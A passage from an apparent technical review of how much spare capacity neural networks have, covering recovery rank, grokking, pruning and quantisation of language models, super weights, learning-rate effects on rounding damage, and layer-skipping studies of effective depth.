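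On this reading, the wider networks use their additional parameters. That fits poorly with the accuracies, which were 96.7% at a width of 64 and 96.9% at 160. If capacity were the constraint, more than doubling the width should have helped more. The wider networks may instead have spread the same job over more directions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and its design differs from that of the teacher-student experiment in ways that may matter. The reference point was the network's random starting weights instead of zero, which also weakened the flattening in the teacher-student setting. Training lasted 2,000 steps of 64 images, or about two passes through the data, with one run per width. The accuracy required of the restored networks was at most 92%, about what a linear classifier achieves.

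A more basic weakness, which Matveev and colleagues point out, is that two networks that compute the same function can have different recovery ranks. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights, for example, leaves the function unchanged but alters the steepest directions. The curvature describes only the area close to the trained weights, whereas a network restored along a few directions can be far from them. The directions also cannot save memory as they stand, because storing each one takes as many numbers as storing the whole network.

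### Parkinson's law

In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models* (2024), Schoots, Jackson and colleagues asked whether trained networks expand to fill the parameters available, as Parkinson's law says work expands to fill the time available. They trained image classifiers at between 0.1 and 5 times a standard width. Then they repeatedly deleted the smallest 2% of each layer's weights, without retraining, until accuracy on held-out images had fallen by 5%. They call the remaining weights the core of the network.

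If a task needs a core of a certain size, that size should stay the same as the network gets wider, and the core should become an ever smaller share of the total. The results for the plain networks on MNIST were as follows. (The last column multiplies the observed share by the number of parameters.)

| Width | Parameters | Share kept if the core stayed the same size | Share actually kept | Approximate size of core |
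|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 23,920 | 100% | 70.6% | 17,000 |
| 0.5× | 125,600 | 91.0% | 50.7% | 64,000 |
| 1× | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 115,000 |
| 2× | 592,400 | 19.5% | 39.0% | 231,000 |
| 5× | 1,931,000 | 6.0% | 32.2% | 622,000 |

From the narrowest plain network to the widest, the number of parameters grew 81-fold and the core grew about 37-fold. The widest network's core was larger than the entire next-widest network, which did the same task. In residual networks, whose layers add their outputs to a running total as in a transformer, the share of parameters kept was between 53% and 55% at every width. Parkinson's law therefore describes the residual networks well but the plain ones only partly.

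The narrowest plain network also had slack. It had fewer than half as many parameters as there were training images, and it still worked after losing about 30% of those parameters.

Schoots and colleagues tested possible explanations without settling on one. One is that weights that start small stay small, so a fixed share can always be removed. This may hold for convolutional networks trained with Adam, where the smallest 40% of weights before and after training overlapped by up to 60% in some layers, compared with the 16% expected by chance. In the plain networks at standard width or above, the overlap was at or below chance. Another explanation is that wide networks compute different functions. The widest plain networks did resemble one another in which images they got right, but the convolutional ones showed no such pattern. The last is that wider networks give each neuron a more specialised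 job, but the evidence for this, from an earlier study, is mixed.

The simplest objection is that the test exaggerates the size of the core because, like the one-shot pruning in the teacher-student experiment, it allows no repairs. The recovery rank doesn't have that flaw, and on MNIST it also grew with width. Wider networks therefore seem to use more of their capacity on this task, although Schoots and colleagues probably overestimate how much more. They trained none of their networks with weight decay.

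### Frivolous units

An earlier study, *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021), counted neurons and reached a more optimistic-sounding conclusion. It distinguished two kinds of neuron that a wide network could do without. A unit is prunable if removing it doesn't change the output much. A unit is redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in the same layer. The copied neuron in the XOR network is redundant but not prunable. A unit can also be prunable without being redundant, if it computes something unique that the later layers don't use.

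Casper and colleagues measured prunability by deleting random sets of units until 20% of the network's answers changed. They measured redundancy by counting how many units a layer could lose while the rest still accounted for 95% of the variation in its activity. They tested networks from a quarter to four times their standard width. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9 and the number of redundant units by 1.8 to 2.2. In nearly every experiment, at least one of the two kinds more than doubled, so frivolous units made up a growing share of the network.

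This finding is compatible with Parkinson's law, though it sounds like the opposite, because a wider network has both more spare parts and more parts that it can't lose as it stands. Casper and colleagues report that the non-frivolous units also increased with width, but more slowly. In the plain networks of Schoots and colleagues, both the core and the removable part grew, and the removable part grew faster.

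Casper and colleagues interpreted the growing number of frivolous units as a sign that networks limit their own complexity. But frivolous units also multiplied in networks they trained on images with random labels, which a network can only memorise, so the presence of these units doesn't show that a network has found a simple rule. Weight decay had only a modest effect on these trends. The scale of the random starting weights mattered more, and in some networks changing it shifted the surplus from prunable units to redundant ones.

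### Grokking

Some tasks can be solved either by memorising the answers or by learning a compact rule, so researchers can watch training replace one solution with the other. A standard example is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. A small transformer trained on some of the 12,769 possible pairs often gets all its training examples right early on but fails on the rest. Much later in training, it starts getting the unseen pairs right too. Power and colleagues reported this delayed improvement in 2021 and called it grokking.

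Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the network ends up using the rule because the rule needs smaller weights. In their terms, a circuit is any mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, the raw scores from which the network calculates its probabilities. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The ordinary loss favours larger logits, but weight decay penalises the larger weights that produce them.

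Suppose that, to produce a logit of 10, the memorising circuit needs a norm of 20 and the circuit that computes the rule needs a norm of 10. The weight penalty, half the sum of the squared weights, is then 200 for the memorising circuit and 50 for the rule circuit. A network that has memorised its training data can therefore lower its total loss by strengthening the rule circuit and weakening the memorising one. The switch comes late because training learns the rule more slowly. Varma and colleagues built a toy model with two fixed tables of answers, one right everywhere and one right only on the training data, and let gradient descent adjust their strengths. Grokking appeared when the table that was right everywhere was more efficient but slower to learn, and disappeared when they removed either property.

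According to the explanation, each new training example increases the norm needed for memorising, but not the norm needed for a rule that already covers the example. Memorising should therefore need a smaller norm than the rule below some critical number of examples, and a larger one above it. Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels and confirmed that memorising more examples required a larger norm for the same logits. For networks that had learned the rule, the number of examples made no difference.

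Varma and colleagues then took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same examples. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, since only the relative efficiency of the two circuits should matter. This reversal, which they call ungrokking, is the best evidence for their account. The networks lost a perfect rule that no training example contradicted, because memorising a few examples took smaller weights. The evidence is weaker for another prediction, that networks near the threshold might settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with clearly intermediate accuracy, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of these would have generalised fully with longer training.

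Grokking shows that training can remove waste, in the form of excess weight norm, even after the network has fitted the data, provided that the objective penalises a large norm. But a network with a low norm doesn't necessarily have few neurons, as in the example of the ReLU neuron split into two half-strength copies. Training also doesn't seem to find the most efficient version of the rule. Efficiency varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting point, and Varma and colleagues suspect that the starting point determines which of many versions a network learns.

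They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. They suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar effect in that case. They also trained with AdamW, so the sum of squares only approximates what their weight decay favoured, though the match between theory and experiment suggests that this made little difference.

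### Model size and the order of learning

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tested whether grokking begins once a network is large enough to hold the table, using two-layer transformers of widely varying width trained on modular division. They first estimated that their transformers could memorise about 0.785 bits of random data per parameter. Half of all division problems for the prime 113 come to 6,328 examples of about 6.8 bits each, so a network needs roughly 55,000 parameters to memorise them.

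Networks well above that size still learned the rule straight away. Room for the table was therefore not enough to make training use it. Song and Ye propose that speed decides, and they measured two times for each network:

- the memorisation time, which is the number of passes through the data (epochs) that it takes to fit the same number of examples with random labels;
- the generalisation time, which is the number of epochs until the network solves 99% of the unseen division problems.

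Very small networks learned neither the table nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones had a shorter generalisation time than memorisation time and learned the rule without delay. As networks grew further, the memorisation time fell faster than the generalisation time. Once the memorisation time was shorter, networks memorised the table first and grokked later.

Song and Ye fitted a formula to each of the two times. For the prime 113, the formulas give roughly these values:

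| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 | Rule at once |
| 400,000 | 25 | 57 | Table first, then rule |
| 10,000,000 | 3 | 2 | Rule at once |

The formulas cross twice because memorisation time levels off in very large networks, while generalisation time keeps falling. A larger prime means more examples, which slows memorising and narrows the range of sizes between the two crossings. According to the formulas, the range closes at a prime of about 168, above which no network should grok consistently. The experiments agreed only roughly. Song and Ye still found five cases of consistent grokking at primes between 173 and 191, but none among the sizes they tried at 193, 197 and 199.

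Across the ten primes in the main experiment, the order of the measured crossing points almost perfectly matched the order of the sizes at which grokking began, with a correlation of 0.988. Grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted, and this gap changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each setup. Tests with different depths and starting weights were inconclusive. The generalisation time also doesn't measure generalisation alone, because a network may be memorising during the same period.

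These results show that storage slack is a poor predictor of what a network will learn. A network with plenty of spare capacity may temporarily use it to store a lookup table, or may never do so, depending on which solution training reaches first.

### From toy tasks to language models

Language models see most of their training text only about once, so they have little chance to memorise it through repetition. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking under these conditions in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that sends each token through only some of its blocks. They used ten saved copies from its pre-training to find when the loss on particular groups of texts became low and stable, and when the model began to answer similar benchmark questions correctly and reliably. The reliable answers usually came later, after a delay that differed between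 groups, and the whole model did not switch at a single moment.

This is weaker evidence for grokking than it looks, because Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the step at which the model's answers became consistently correct. That sorting partly produces the jump in each group's accuracy at that step. Their internal measurements are more informative. After the loss on a set of texts had settled, the routes that different texts took through the model's blocks became more alike, which suggests that the model was starting to process them with shared computations.

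Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical and found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena. Code length, which measures how compactly held-out examples can be encoded, fell mostly during the delay, but the model's internal representation of the grammatical concepts occupied more dimensions afterwards.

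Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic models, but they don't expect the sharp switch to occur there. Modular addition has an efficient solution that is learned slowly and an inefficient one that is learned quickly, with nothing in between. Predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, each with its own circuits and learning speed. Efficiency is also harder to define for text prediction, because no circuit gets all of the training data right.

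The flattening in the teacher-student experiment similarly depends on the network having saturated its task. Larger language models still predict text better than smaller ones, so pre-training as a whole resembles the narrow students more than the wide ones. Some individual skills may well be saturated, though. Checking this with the recovery rank would take a lot of compute. The MNIST experiments alone took Matveev and colleagues about 150 hours of GPU time, for networks with at most 153,000 parameters. For models with billions of parameters, the practical tests of parameter slack are still deleting weights or rounding them off.

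## Removing weights and storing them at lower precision

Deleting weights and rounding them are both ways to deliberately damage a model and measure the harm. As with the XOR network, the result depends on the method, and a crude method makes a model appear to have less parameter slack than it does.

### Choosing which weights to delete

Magnitude pruning assumes that the smallest weights matter least. It takes three steps:

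1. Rank the weights by absolute value, either within each layer or across the whole network.
2. Set a chosen share of them to zero, starting with the smallest.
3. Test the network. Then either stop (one-shot pruning) or retrain the remaining weights and start again.

The size of a weight is a poor guide to its effect on the output when its input is unusually large or small. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.5a + 2b, where a is usually around 10 and b around 0.1. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.5 first, which changes the output by about 5. Deleting the 2 would have changed it by only about 0.2.

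Curvature-based pruning estimates the rise in the loss instead. The classic version is Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla presented in 1989. At the end of training the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the loss around each weight has roughly the shape of a bowl. If h is the curvature of the bowl (the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight w), setting w to zero raises the loss by about

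½ · h · w²

The procedure is to train the network, estimate how much deleting each weight would increase the loss, delete the weights with the smallest estimates, retrain and repeat. In the example, if the loss is half the squared error, h is the average squared input, which is 100 for a and 0.01 for b. The estimated increases are then 12.5 for a and 0.02 for b, so the method correctly deletes the weight of 2.

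Optimal Brain Damage treats each weight separately, so it misjudges weights that contribute to the same output. If two duplicate weights each contribute 1 to an output, deleting one raises the error by 0.5, but deleting both raises it by 2, not the 1 you get by adding the separate estimates. Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) also includes the curvature between pairs of weights and calculates how the remaining weights should change to make up for a deletion, which automates the kind of repair that the XOR network needed.

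A model with billions of weights has far too many pairs for that calculation. SparseGPT, a method from 2023, solves a smaller problem in each layer. It deletes weights and adjusts the others so that the layer's outputs on some sample texts change as little as possible. Wanda, from the same year, doesn't adjust the remaining weights. It ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, which is enough to get the example right.

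How much pruning harms a model depends heavily on the method. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared all three by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Magnitude pruning did so much damage that the study left it out of its later tests. SparseGPT and Wanda kept most of the models close to their original perplexity, but Wanda raised Falcon 7B's from 19.9 to 85.7.

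### Rounding the weights

Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, describe the standard way of rounding to whole numbers:

1. Take a group of weights, such as one row of a matrix, and find the largest absolute value.
2. Lay out evenly spaced levels so that this value falls on the highest one. Four bits allow 16 levels, numbered from −8 to 7.
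3. Replace each weight with the number of the nearest level.
4. Store these numbers and the spacing, and multiply them together again when the model runs.

If the largest weight is 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. A single outlier of 7 would widen the spacing to 1, and every weight between -0.5 and 0.5 would become zero. To limit this problem, most methods give each small group of weights its own spacing. A typical group has 128 weights (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*).

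Early methods were designed to keep the rounded weights close to the originals. Many newer ones use sample texts to help keep each layer's outputs close to the original outputs. GPTQ, one of the most popular, rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the errors so far, much as Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusts the remaining weights after deleting one.

### Lottery tickets and random neurons

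Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis (2018) concerns what surplus weights do during training. They trained small image classifiers, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their values from before training, and trained again. The smaller networks could match the full network's accuracy with less than 10–20% of its weights, but they did worse with new random starting values. Most of the weights were therefore unnecessary even for training if one knew which to keep, but finding that out required training the full network first. Weights that are slack at the end may have been useful earlier because they gave training more possible starting points.

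Lottery tickets require a careful choice of weights, but a random choice of whole neurons is often good enough. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues showed this in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023). They picked neurons at random from the last hidden layer of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, then trained a new linear classifier on only those neurons' activity to sort a different set of images. In ResNet50, a standard network whose last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, a random 20% of them gave an accuracy within 5% of the full layer's on a task with ten classes.

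The share of these neurons that could be removed depended heavily on the task. While keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy, ResNet50 could lose 90% of them when sorting pets by breed, but only 20% when sorting flowers into 102 kinds. Across the models and tasks in the main comparison, the share ranged from 20% to 95%. A random set of k neurons performed about as well as the k directions in which the layer's activity varied most, so the useful information was spread over the whole layer. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the network with a narrower last layer, the redundancy shrank considerably.

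These neurons were redundant, but removing them required a new classifier to compensate for their loss. The experiment also left all the earlier layers intact. Most of the new tasks were much easier than sorting images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so some of the dropped neurons may have held information needed only for the original task.

### How much language models can lose

Language models can probably lose between a third and a half of their individual weights without retraining. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jaiswal and colleagues that put the share at 30–50% for pre-trained transformers, with performance collapsing rapidly beyond a sharp threshold. Up to that threshold, magnitude pruning did as well as more compute-intensive lottery-ticket methods. Magnitude pruning did better here than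 in the comparison with SparseGPT and Wanda, so the threshold evidently depends on the model.

Some of the digits used to store each number in a network are also slack. Kumar and colleagues estimate that training uses computation most efficiently at 7 to 8 bits per number, whereas 16 was standard at the time. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

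Removing larger pieces does harm sooner. *PIP* (2025) presents a method that keeps the layers it identifies as critical, and reports these perplexities for OPT, an older family of models:

| Model | Original | 12.5% removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

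The damage accelerates, and it is greatest in the smallest model. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) found a similar effect of size after removing layers and training the rest of the model to turn texts into lists of numbers for comparison and search. Removing 30–40% raised the training loss only a little. The loss depended more on how many parameters were left than on the share removed, and the paper predicts that performance will drop sharply as a model approaches one billion parameters. A percentage measured on one model may therefore not apply to a smaller one.

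Much more of a model can be removed if it is retrained, especially if removal and retraining alternate. In *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues ran models on maths problems with worked solutions to find neurons that stayed almost inactive and layers that barely changed the residual stream. They removed a few of these, retrained the model on the same kind of maths, and repeated the cycle until about 5 billion parameters were left. For comparison, they also removed everything in a single step and then retrained for the same number of hours. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

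| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 54.7 | 16.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama3-8B, cut in one step | 44.6 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| Llama3-8B, cut gradually | 52.5 | 18.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemma2-9B, original | 70.0 | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, cut in one step | 58.7 | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, cut gradually | 70.6 | 26.4 | 26.2 |

Llama3 improved on two of the three tests after losing its last two layers and 7,000 neurons from each of the others. But the comparison is biased towards the smaller models, because they received many hours of extra training on maths and the originals did not. With the same training, the original Llama3 might well have improved by more, and the gap between its score and the smaller model's would show how much the cuts reduced performance. On a test of writing computer programs, the smaller Llama3 dropped from 50% to 45%.

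### Super weights

A model that still works after losing billions of weights may fail if one particular weight is removed. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B, which they call a super weight, to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211, and it wrote gibberish. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.1, even though some of those 7,000 were larger than the super weight.

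They found the super weight by its effect on the activity inside the model. All the super weights they identified are in the matrices that carry the output of a layer's neurons back to the residual stream, mostly in early layers. They looked for a layer where both the input and the output of this matrix contained a spike, meaning an extremely large number. The positions of the two spikes give the row and column of the weight that connects them. They then deleted that weight and repeated the search until the spikes had mostly disappeared. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

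The super weight of Llama-7B multiplies an already large number into an enormous one, which then stays in the residual stream through all the later layers. Without the weight, this number shrinks by 75%, and the model puts far too much probability on common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. When Yu and colleagues restored the number but left the weight at zero, the model regained only about 42% of its lost accuracy, so the shrunken number explains only part of the damage.

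Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, two deletions raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. The group also deleted weights in five other models, saw no effect, and concluded that not all language models depend on super weights. That conclusion doesn't follow, because they chose these weights by size, which was already known to be a bad guide to super weights. Searching by spikes found super weights in at least one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, according to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025).

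The evidence of exceptions is better among mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their blocks, called experts. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, used spikes to search four such models for super weights and deleted the candidates. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text, after losing three of its roughly 30 billion weights. Wesel suspects that the other models were trained in a way that spreads work more evenly among the experts, so that no single weight becomes essential, but the post doesn't test this. The search may also have missed some super weights, because the other models still had spikes that Wesel could not trace to any one weight.

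Even a super weight can be replaced. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting one from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to a single row of a weight matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance through a different mechanism rather than by relearning the old value. This is only one informal experiment, but it resembles the repair of the XOR network.

Super weights also show how unevenly slack is distributed. An average such as "40% of the weights are removable" describes a network in which most weights hardly matter individually and a handful matter enormously. Random damage is a bad test partly because deleting one weight at random from Llama-7B would almost always miss the super weight.

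### Whether longer training uses up slack

A model that has learned more might need its digits more. To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded the weights with GPTQ, and measured how much the loss rose. They fitted the following formula:

rise in loss = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C is a constant. Doubling the training data increases the damage by about 42%, and doubling the model's size reduces it by about 21%. Removing each bit multiplies the damage by more than five. With these values, a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much data has about 45% more damage, although Kumar and colleagues treat the exponents of D and N as similar, which would make the damage depend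 mainly on tokens per parameter. They warn that the exact numbers depend on the architecture and the data.

More data also lowers the loss before rounding, but by less and less, while the damage from rounding keeps growing. Eventually, further training makes the rounded model worse. At 8 bits, this would take an unrealistic amount of data. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, the effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that.

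Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. If so, longer training uses up parameter slack. The Pythia experiment by Urdshals and colleagues is consistent with this, because the models needed more levels as training went on.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues attribute the growing damage to the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent. Developers lower it during training so that the weights can settle. Kumar and colleagues used a schedule that lowers it gradually over almost the whole run, so a run with more tokens also takes more steps at low learning rates. Their formula can't separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of those extra steps. They also tried another schedule on their smallest model and still found growing damage, but that schedule lowered the learning rate throughout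 the run too.

The alternative is to keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it quickly at the end, in a cooldown. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was trained this way on 11 trillion tokens, and its developers published copies from many points in training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded the weights in these copies to lower precision. The damage from rounding rose early in training, stayed almost level for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply in the cooldown to well above any earlier value. Other open models showed similar jumps.

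Public training runs can't isolate the cause, because developers often change the data at the same time as the learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained their own model with 160 million parameters. They kept the learning rate constant for up to 100 billion tokens and ran separate cooldowns from several points, starting at 12 billion tokens. Damage after the cooldown was about the same at every training length. They also repeated the original comparison with gradually falling learning rates and again found that damage grew with the number of tokens. In a model with 70 million parameters, damage still grew with a constant rate and a cooldown, but more slowly than with a gradually falling rate.

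The separate cooldowns test the effect of tokens better, because they vary the amount of data while keeping the learning rate before the cooldown the same. They show that more data doesn't always increase the damage, but they don't rule out that it sometimes does. At 100 billion tokens, the 160-million-parameter model had seen about 625 tokens per parameter, and many small models now train on several times as many. The 70-million-parameter model, for which the formula predicts more damage from the same amount of data, did get worse. The large study by Kumar and colleagues is still good evidence of what happens under a common training schedule, which is what a developer using that schedule needs to know, but it is much weaker evidence of why it happens.

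Pythia's learning rate also fell during training, which may partly explain its growing need for precision.

Curvature probably explains the effect of the cooldown. In the 160-million-parameter model, the total curvature of the loss stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply in the cooldown, just as the damage did. As with deleting a weight, a rounding error raises the loss by about half the curvature times the square of the change, so the same error does more harm when the curvature is higher. Large training steps keep perturbing the weights, which probably stops the model from relying on their last digits. The smaller steps of the cooldown remove this perturbation. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues found that models trained with coarsely rounded weights were damaged less by further rounding after training.

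If that is right, developers can recover some of the slack. Averaging saved copies of the 160-million-parameter model from the constant phase gave a better 3-bit model than any of the cooldowns did, although the cooldowns were better at full precision. Among models with similar loss, those trained at higher learning rates were also easier to round. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts after pre-training reduced the damage from rounding, a later stage that added reasoning skills increased it, and fine-tuning reduced it again. The damage wouldn't rise and fall like this if it came simply from the model filling up with information.

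Neither study shows whether the number of training tokens matters in large models once the learning-rate schedule is fixed. Testing this would require training a model with billions of parameters at a constant learning rate on thousands of tokens per parameter, and running cooldowns of equal length from many points during training.

### When a removal succeeds or fails

Removing part of a network without lowering its test scores shows slack only on what those tests measure. Zhao and colleagues deleted neurons that were inactive on maths, then tested the model on maths and some code. A neuron that is inactive on algebra may still be used for French or medieval history, and their tests would not detect its loss.

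Even on one subject, the format of the test matters. When Subramanian and colleagues deleted two super weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,000, yet it still answered 60.5% of a set of four-option science questions correctly. It had scored 73.3% before, and guessing would give about 25%. In Wesel's experiment, Qwen3-MoE without its super weights also stayed above chance on a multiple-choice exam, although in conversation it produced only strings of repeated symbols. To score on such a test, a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the other three, even if it would never write any of them. (Compression can also leave a benchmark score unchanged while altering which questions the model gets right.)

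A failed removal is even harder to interpret, because a better method might have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-7B to about 5 billion parameters and tried to restore its performance with reinforcement learning. The model scored zero on all three maths tests when they cut it in one step, but 84.9% on GSM8K when they cut it gradually, against 85.7% for the original. About 5 billion parameters are therefore enough for school maths, though the one-step result alone might have suggested otherwise. The one-step version probably failed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that a model already produces occasionally, and this one often produced incoherent text.

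If removing some of a network's weights or storing them at lower precision leaves its performance intact, the network had at least that much slack on the tasks tested. A failed attempt doesn't set a maximum, because a better method might succeed. The minimum slack found in published work has tended to rise as methods progressed from deleting small weights, to adjusting the remaining weights, to retraining between rounds of deletion. Part of that rise comes from applying better methods to the same models, so it isn't evidence that newer models have more slack.

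## Skipping layers in language models

Researchers measure compute slack by skipping whole layers. Deleting weights makes a model smaller, but each token still passes through every remaining layer. A model can run with a layer skipped because the later layers still receive the residual stream, without the skipped layer's addition. Most of this research tries to find a model's effective depth, which is the layer after which the model mostly refines its prediction instead of building new features.

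### The experiment and the logit lens

Much of the recent work follows Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers, and checked the results on other Llama 3.1 models and on the Qwen 3 family. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text, usually a school maths problem, and record the residual stream after every layer.
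2. Run it again on the same text but skip one layer, so that the stream passes that point unchanged.
3. For each later layer, compare what it added to the stream in the two runs, and divide the size of the difference by the size of the original addition.
4. Compare the final probabilities in the two runs.

In step 3, a result of 0 means the later layer did the same thing without the skipped layer. A result of 1 means the change was as large as what the later layer originally added. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest value over all tokens and texts, because a model may need some late layers only occasionally.

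At each token, a layer can help predict the next token and can also prepare information that attention heads will use at later positions. To isolate the second function, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effects only after it.

In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, a way to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer, without removing anything from the model. A model normally turns its residual stream into probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same final step to the stream after an earlier layer. One can then compare the early prediction with the final one by counting how many of the five most likely tokens they share, or by calculating the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical.

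### A change near the middle

In Llama 3.1 70B, several measurements change at about the same depth, near the middle of the model.

- The size of each layer's addition, relative to the stream, is fairly steady in the first half and then drops sharply, especially for attention. It rises again in the last few layers.
- Much of the first half partly cancels what is already in the stream, whereas the second half reinforces it. Csordás and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.
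- Skipping a layer in the second half hardly affects the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.
- The predictions from the logit lens start to approach the final prediction quickly.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the model collects and combines information, while the second half adjusts the probabilities for the next token. Most of these measurements come from only ten maths problems, but the pattern also appears in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and in the 70B version trained to follow instructions.

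The pattern is weaker in Qwen 3, and the largest model tested from that family, Qwen 3 32B, is an exception. Judged by the size of each layer's additions, it uses all its layers. Its early layers seem to work mostly independently of one another, and it starts to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40. Its late layers still have less effect on future tokens.

### What the late layers do for the current token

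The later half of Llama's layers is not slack, although these layers depend little on one another. In the same experiments, Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer at every token and measured the effect on all the predictions, including the one for the current token. The late layers mattered about as much as the earlier ones.

The small effect on future tokens also applies only to fixed text, since the model read the same words in both runs of the experiment. When a model writes its own text, a late layer that changes which token the model picks also changes what it reads from then on.

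Csordás and colleagues still consider it wasteful for a model to spend half its layers on matching probabilities, because most uses depend only on the top few tokens. But matching probabilities lowers the pre-training loss. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.18, even if the model's first choice stays the same. The late layers are therefore not slack with respect to the pre-training loss, although some of their work may be slack for a user who only needs the most likely answer. This may be why removing many layers has little effect on some test scores. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, although the model got worse at maths.

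Deeper models also tend to perform better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores among 132 open base models, even when they controlled for width. This is only a correlation, and newer model families may be both deeper and better trained, but the result held when the researchers accounted for model family.

### Harder problems and deeper models

A transformer can use the result of one layer only in later layers. If it solves a problem in several steps while processing a single token, the later steps have to happen in deeper layers, so problems with more steps should need more depth.

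Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the pre-trained models use later layers more for harder problems. They calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, for maths problems of different difficulty and for questions that require a chain of several facts. The score did not rise with the difficulty or the number of facts. In a related test, they replaced one token's stream with an uninformative average at a chosen layer to find how deep into the network the model still needed that token. In arithmetic problems, the numbers for the last step stopped mattering at about the same depth as those for the first.

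The depth scores used only 20 examples per level of difficulty, and the second test relied on inspecting individual problems. A more basic limitation is that these results don't show how the models solve the harder problems. They may do several things in parallel, or use a separate memorised circuit for each type of problem. When a model writes out its reasoning, it can also carry intermediate results from one token to the next, so it needs less depth at each token.

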